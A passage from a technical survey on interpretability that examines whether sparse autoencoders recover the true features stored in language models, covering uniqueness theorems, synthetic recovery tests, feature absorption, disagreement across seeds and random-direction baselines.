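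This result suggests that the months' correlations with one another are not essential to the circle, at least for word vectors. It is compatible with Prieto and colleagues' account if seasonal words such as "Christmas" play the same role in their networks. Both explanations are based on how often pairs of words occur together, so finding another circle in a language model would not distinguish between them.

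The two explanations differ on what should happen in a wider layer. If the circle comes from co-occurrence statistics, it should remain however wide the layer is, because with enough dimensions the inner products between word vectors reproduce the co-occurrence table. In the autoencoder, widening the layer brings the inner products closer to the identity matrix, and the circle fades unless weight decay preserves it. One could test this by training language models on the same text with different widths and strengths of weight decay, then measuring how much the months' directions overlap. If the overlap shrank with width and grew with weight decay, that would favor compression. If it hardly changed, the circle would more likely be part of what the model learns about language than a way of saving space.

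Changing the training text would test whether the circle comes from calculation instead. Suppose researchers swapped "March" and "September" everywhere except in passages that state the order of the months or calculate dates. Both statistical accounts predict that the two names would trade places on the circle. If the model arranges the months mainly to do calendar arithmetic, the two names should stay in place.

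## Can sparse autoencoders recover the true features?

Most of the feature counts, clusters and circles reported for language models came from SAE dictionaries. Comparing these results with the theory assumes that an SAE's latents are close to the features the network stores. The recovery theorems don't guarantee this, because they assume W is known, while an SAE has to learn W too. Two dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well while containing different directions.

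### When only one dictionary fits

Hillar and Sommer (2011; journal version 2015), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, gave conditions under which this ambiguity disappears. They assume that every activation vector h is exactly Wx, that x has at most k nonzero entries, and that W never maps two different vectors of this kind to the same h. They proved that there is then a set of k·C(n, k)² sparse vectors x that is enough to identify W's directions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. Any dictionary of n directions that reconstructs the activations of all these vectors exactly, using at most k directions for each, must have the same directions as W, apart from their order and scale.

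The proof is easy for k = 1. Every activation vector is then a multiple of one direction in W and of one direction in the rival dictionary, so each true direction is parallel to a rival one. No two true directions are parallel, so the directions match one to one. For larger k, the samples that share a set of active features span a k-dimensional subspace. With enough samples from each set, at least k of them must also use the same set of rival directions, so both dictionaries produce the same subspaces. Intersecting these subspaces repeatedly leaves the lines along individual directions.

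If the feature strengths are random, k + 1 samples from each possible set of k active features are enough with probability 1. That is still about 4 × 10¹⁵ samples for the task Isely and colleagues had solved, which has 256 features with 8 active. Hillar and Sommer point out that experiments have succeeded with less data than these bounds require.

Which of the conditions does a trained language model meet?

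| Condition | Status in a trained language model |
|---|---|
| Activations are exact sums of feature directions | Unknown, and SAEs always leave a remainder |
| At most k features are active, with n and k known | Unknown, since the researcher chooses both numbers |
| No two sparse vectors share an activation vector | Unknown, and any antipodal pair breaks it, even for k = 1, because the theorem allows negative values |
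| Samples cover every set of k features | Almost certainly false, because many features never occur together |

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) considers noisy signals, which would relax the first condition. Even if all the conditions were met, uniqueness would not guarantee that training finds the right dictionary. Shi and colleagues cite a proof from 2025 that one variant of the SAE recovers the features under a particular model of the activations. They also cite an analysis from the same year in which the best possible SAE recovers the features only if they are extremely sparse.

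### Tests with known features

Researchers can measure recovery directly if they choose the features themselves. In 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge generated activations from a known dictionary and trained SAEs on them. With suitable settings, the SAEs recovered the dictionary's directions almost exactly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) notes that early tests of this kind typically used only about two latents per dimension, whereas SAEs trained on language models often have 32 or more.

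Even in a small test, the settings matter a great deal. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained the toy network of Elhage and colleagues with 32 features, 8 dimensions and p = 0.05. The network stored 22 features and dropped the ten least important. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on its activations, and counted a stored feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring the sign. These are the averages over three runs:

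| Latents allowed per input | Reconstruction error | Stored features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

The SAEs that reconstructed the activations best recovered the fewest features. On average only about one stored feature is active per input, so an SAE allowed 13 active latents has far more than it needs, and many different dictionaries can reconstruct the activations well. The uniqueness theorem excludes this case by requiring any alternative code to be as sparse as the true one. For a language model, nobody knows the right number of active latents, and choosing it by reconstruction error would favour the bottom row of this table.

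Korznikov and colleagues made the task much harder, with 3,200 features in random directions in 100 dimensions and 20 active on average. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents on every input, recovered 99.9% of them. Three other popular designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. One of these was BatchTopK, which fixes the number of active latents only on average over a batch. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any of its latents.

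When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. The missing features hardly affect the explained variance because most are rarely active. We can calculate from the chosen frequencies that the most common 8% of features supply about 55% of the total activity, and the rarest 57% supply only about 1.4%.

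### Antipodal pairs and latents that never respond

An SAE can find a feature's direction without having a latent that responds to it. Bal tested this by presenting each stored feature on its own 500 times and recording whether the matched latent became active. In an SAE with four active latents, all 22 features passed the cosine test, but two of the matched latents (9%) never responded, even though their cosines were 0.9997 and 0.9998. In an SAE with 13 active latents, 18 features passed and three of the matched latents (17%) never responded.

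The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, up to 77% of the features that pass the test. That figure comes from an earlier run and is 17 out of all 22 matched pairs, whether or not they passed. Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having a cosine above 0.90.

All five silent matches in the later run involve antipodal pairs. For example, features 1 and 8 have a cosine of −0.9998. One latent points along feature 1, so it is also the closest match for feature 8 when the sign is ignored. Since the encoder passes only positive values, feature 1 always activates this latent and feature 8 never does. Removing the latent therefore has no effect on feature 8. Forcing the latent to a negative value raises feature 8's output by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. Bal concludes that such a latent is useless for monitoring the feature but can still steer it.

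Bal's explanation is that the SAE learned one latent for each shared axis. This is incomplete, because a latent that never responds to feature 8 can't help to rebuild it. Failing to rebuild a stored feature of length 1 would add about 0.016 to the average squared error, and the total error of the SAEs with four active latents was only about 0.011. Other latents must therefore rebuild feature 8, perhaps including one that points along its own direction with a cosine slightly below 0.9997. Bal's matching would overlook that latent, because it takes only the closest one and ignores the sign of the cosine. The audit shows that an unsigned cosine is a poor test of recovery, but it doesn't show that antipodal features lack working latents.

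Bal also applied the audit to a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. The true directions in GPT-2 small are unknown, so Bal estimated each one as the difference between the average activations for the positive and negative prompts. Only seven of the estimated directions had a cosine of at least 0.5 with any latent, and one of those seven latents never responded. These numbers are too small to estimate a rate.

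### Encoders that take more than one step

The encoder of a standard SAE computes every latent from h in a single step, so it has the limits of a linear readout with a threshold, which can be serious. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, with 20 active features of strength 1 in 100 dimensions, the interference on a typical reading is about √(20/100), or 0.45. Even if an encoder used all 3,200 true directions and kept the 20 largest readings, only about seven would belong to active features.

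Language models may be less crowded. The main SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B have 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions, with 160 active at a time. If those latents were real features with random directions and equal strengths, about 70% of choices would be correct by the same calculation.

Iterative methods do better because they remove the contribution of the features they have already found. In the earlier example with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the reading along the third direction is 0.8 when only the second feature is active, at strength 1. A ReLU encoder using these directions needs a bias of −0.8 to suppress this false reading, but then it misses the third feature at strengths of 0.8 or less. Matching pursuit instead picks the direction with the largest reading, subtracts the component of h along it and reads the remainder. Nothing is left after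 it picks the second direction, so it needs no bias and can still detect the third feature at strength 0.5. A TopK encoder that keeps one latent also gets this case right. When several features are active, however, a TopK encoder has to choose all of them from the original readings, which still contain the interference.

Costa and colleagues built matching pursuit into an SAE in 2025. Vompa compared that design with a new one based on iterative hard thresholding, which uses the remainder to correct all the estimates at once, keeps the k largest and repeats. The comparison used 32 active latents and dictionaries four times as wide as the layer, on activations from the image model CLIP and the language model Qwen3-4B:

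| Encoder | CLIP: R² | CLIP: rise in loss | Qwen3-4B: R² | Qwen3-4B: rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step TopK | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.999 | 0.100 |
| Iterative thresholding, 16 steps | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.999 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.999 | 0.041 |

The rise in loss measures how much worse the model performs when the reconstruction replaces its activations. Both iterative encoders helped on CLIP. On Qwen3-4B, matching pursuit removed more than half of the rise, while 16 steps of thresholding increased it. Vompa attributes the difference to a few extremely large activations in the language model, which matching pursuit can subtract before it selects smaller features. Either iterative encoder takes roughly 16 times as much computation as the one-step version.

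These are gains in reconstruction, and in Bal's toy network better reconstruction came with worse feature recovery. Vompa kept the number of active latents fixed, which rules out the simplest way this could happen, but nobody can check the new latents against Qwen's true features. A stronger encoder might also recover features that the network's own layers can't read. Bricken and colleagues preferred SAEs because of this risk.

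### Absorbed features and disagreeing seeds

Some errors come from the sparsity objective and would remain even with a perfect encoder. Suppose a network stores "begins with S" along a direction a and the word "short" along an orthogonal direction b, each with length 1 and strength 1. Every time "short" occurs, both features are active, so the activation vector is h = a + b. An SAE with latents along a and b needs both to reconstruct h, with a total activity of 2. If it replaces b with the direction (a + b)/√2, one latent with activity 1.41 reconstructs the same vector. Nothing changes for other words that begin with S. The second dictionary is sparser and just as accurate, so it has a lower training loss, although its "begins with S" latent no longer responds to "short".

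David Chanin and colleagues named this effect feature absorption in *A Is for Absorption* (2024), and found it in SAEs trained on language models. According to Bal's summary of their work, it arises when features form a hierarchy, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity doesn't fix it. Absorption also shows why the uniqueness theorem requires samples of every combination. The word "short" never occurs without its first letter, so nothing in the data forces the SAE to separate the two.

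If the data determined a single dictionary and training found it, SAEs that start from different random weights (seeds) would end up with the same latents. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). When they trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, although TopK recovered the most features in the synthetic tests.

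The unshared latents could still be real features. If the layer stores millions of features, two dictionaries of 131,000 could each contain a different selection of them. But the disagreement does show that neither dictionary can be treated as the complete list. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's features as a useful way to break up the activations, and don't claim that the model uses the same list.

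### How well do random directions score?

Without the true features, researchers judge SAEs by indirect measures. Korznikov and colleagues asked how high an SAE can score if it is prevented from learning properly. They trained three restricted versions:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
- A soft-frozen decoder can adjust each direction, but the cosine with its random starting point must stay at or above 0.8.
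- A frozen encoder keeps its random readout directions, so only the thresholds and the decoder can learn.

For BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the average scores over three seeds were:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
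| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how accurately a classifier can detect a concept, such as the language of a text, from the latents most relevant to that concept. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country a city is in, without altering others. In a description test like that of Cunningham and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's predictions of whether a text would activate a latent were 90% accurate for the trained SAE and 88% accurate for the soft-frozen one. These scores are close enough that a good result on any one measure is weak evidence that an SAE has found real features.

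But the claim that random baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. The paper's main comparison takes the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline comes close to the trained SAEs on all of them. Fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing, with only three seeds each. The table also shows a wide gap between the trained and soft-frozen versions when the classifier can use five latents.

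The editing score averages the success rate at changing the chosen fact and the success rate at leaving the others alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One baseline on Llama-3-8B scored 0.485 even though it explained none of the variance and its probing accuracy was at chance. Relative to a score of about 0.5, the frozen decoder's 0.55 is a small effect, and the trained SAE's 0.72 is a much larger one.

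The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to almost any feature, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. So training can turn these latents a long way towards a feature, though it can't align them with it exactly. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of about 0.3, the one-latent probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The measures are therefore fairly insensitive to direction, though not completely.

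Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They consider the defence that latents may represent features in groups, but answer that people label and steer latents individually, so a dictionary that works only as a whole would undermine those uses. Anyone who relies on a particular latent can test it by intervention. Shi and colleagues conclude that recovered features have been useful for detection and editing in particular settings, despite the documented failures.

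### The unexplained remainder

At the same sparsity, the fully trained SAEs on Gemma and Llama left 11% to 20% of the variance unexplained. Explained variance is a poor measure of how much information an SAE misses. In the synthetic test, more than half of the features accounted for only a tiny share of the variance. In Vompa's experiment, the one-step SAE explained 99.9% of the variance in Qwen3-4B, probably because the few extreme activations account for most of it, but the model's loss rose by 0.10. On CLIP, it left 30% of the variance unexplained, but the loss rose by only 0.06.

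The remainder could contain rare features, which would mean that the network stores even more features than the dictionaries suggest. It could also contain dense information that no sparse dictionary would capture, in which case the sparse sum describes only part of the layer. Other possibilities are curves that a few latents approximate badly and noise that the network never uses.

### Which comparisons depend on the dictionary?

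These doubts don't affect the results from the toy models, the bag-of-words networks or the tests on token vectors, because none of them used SAEs to identify features. They also don't affect the strongest evidence on shapes in language models. SAEs helped researchers find the circle of weekdays and the counting curve, but the later measurements used average activations for days and counts that the researchers themselves had labelled.

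Gao and colleagues' comparison with random noise is also valid, because it requires only that a larger dictionary reduce the error more on real activations than on noise. The random baselines support it, since evenly scattered frozen directions explained 43% of the variance on layer 12 of Gemma, about half as much as learned directions. The activations have structure that suits a sparse dictionary, whether or not each latent is a feature.

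Counts of features are less reliable. The number of latents, how often they are active and how many concepts have a latent all depend on the learned dictionary, which would be partly different if the autoencoder were trained with another random seed. Bereska and colleagues' count of effective features has the same problem, as does Gorton and Lewis's use of reconstruction error to compare robust networks.

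The geometry of the latents is the least reliable part of what an SAE recovers. In the absorption example, the network stores two orthogonal features, but the learned directions have a cosine of 0.71. Two words that absorb the same first letter would have latents with a cosine of 0.5, so absorption could produce clusters of related latents even if the network's own directions had none. Because the SAE can change the geometry in this way, the absence of small polytopes from SAE dictionaries is weak evidence that language models don't form them. To test a claim about clusters, researchers could check whether the clusters reappear in SAEs trained with different seeds, then train an SAE on synthetic activations whose features form the same hierarchy but have orthogonal directions. If similar clusters appeared there, the SAE would have created them.
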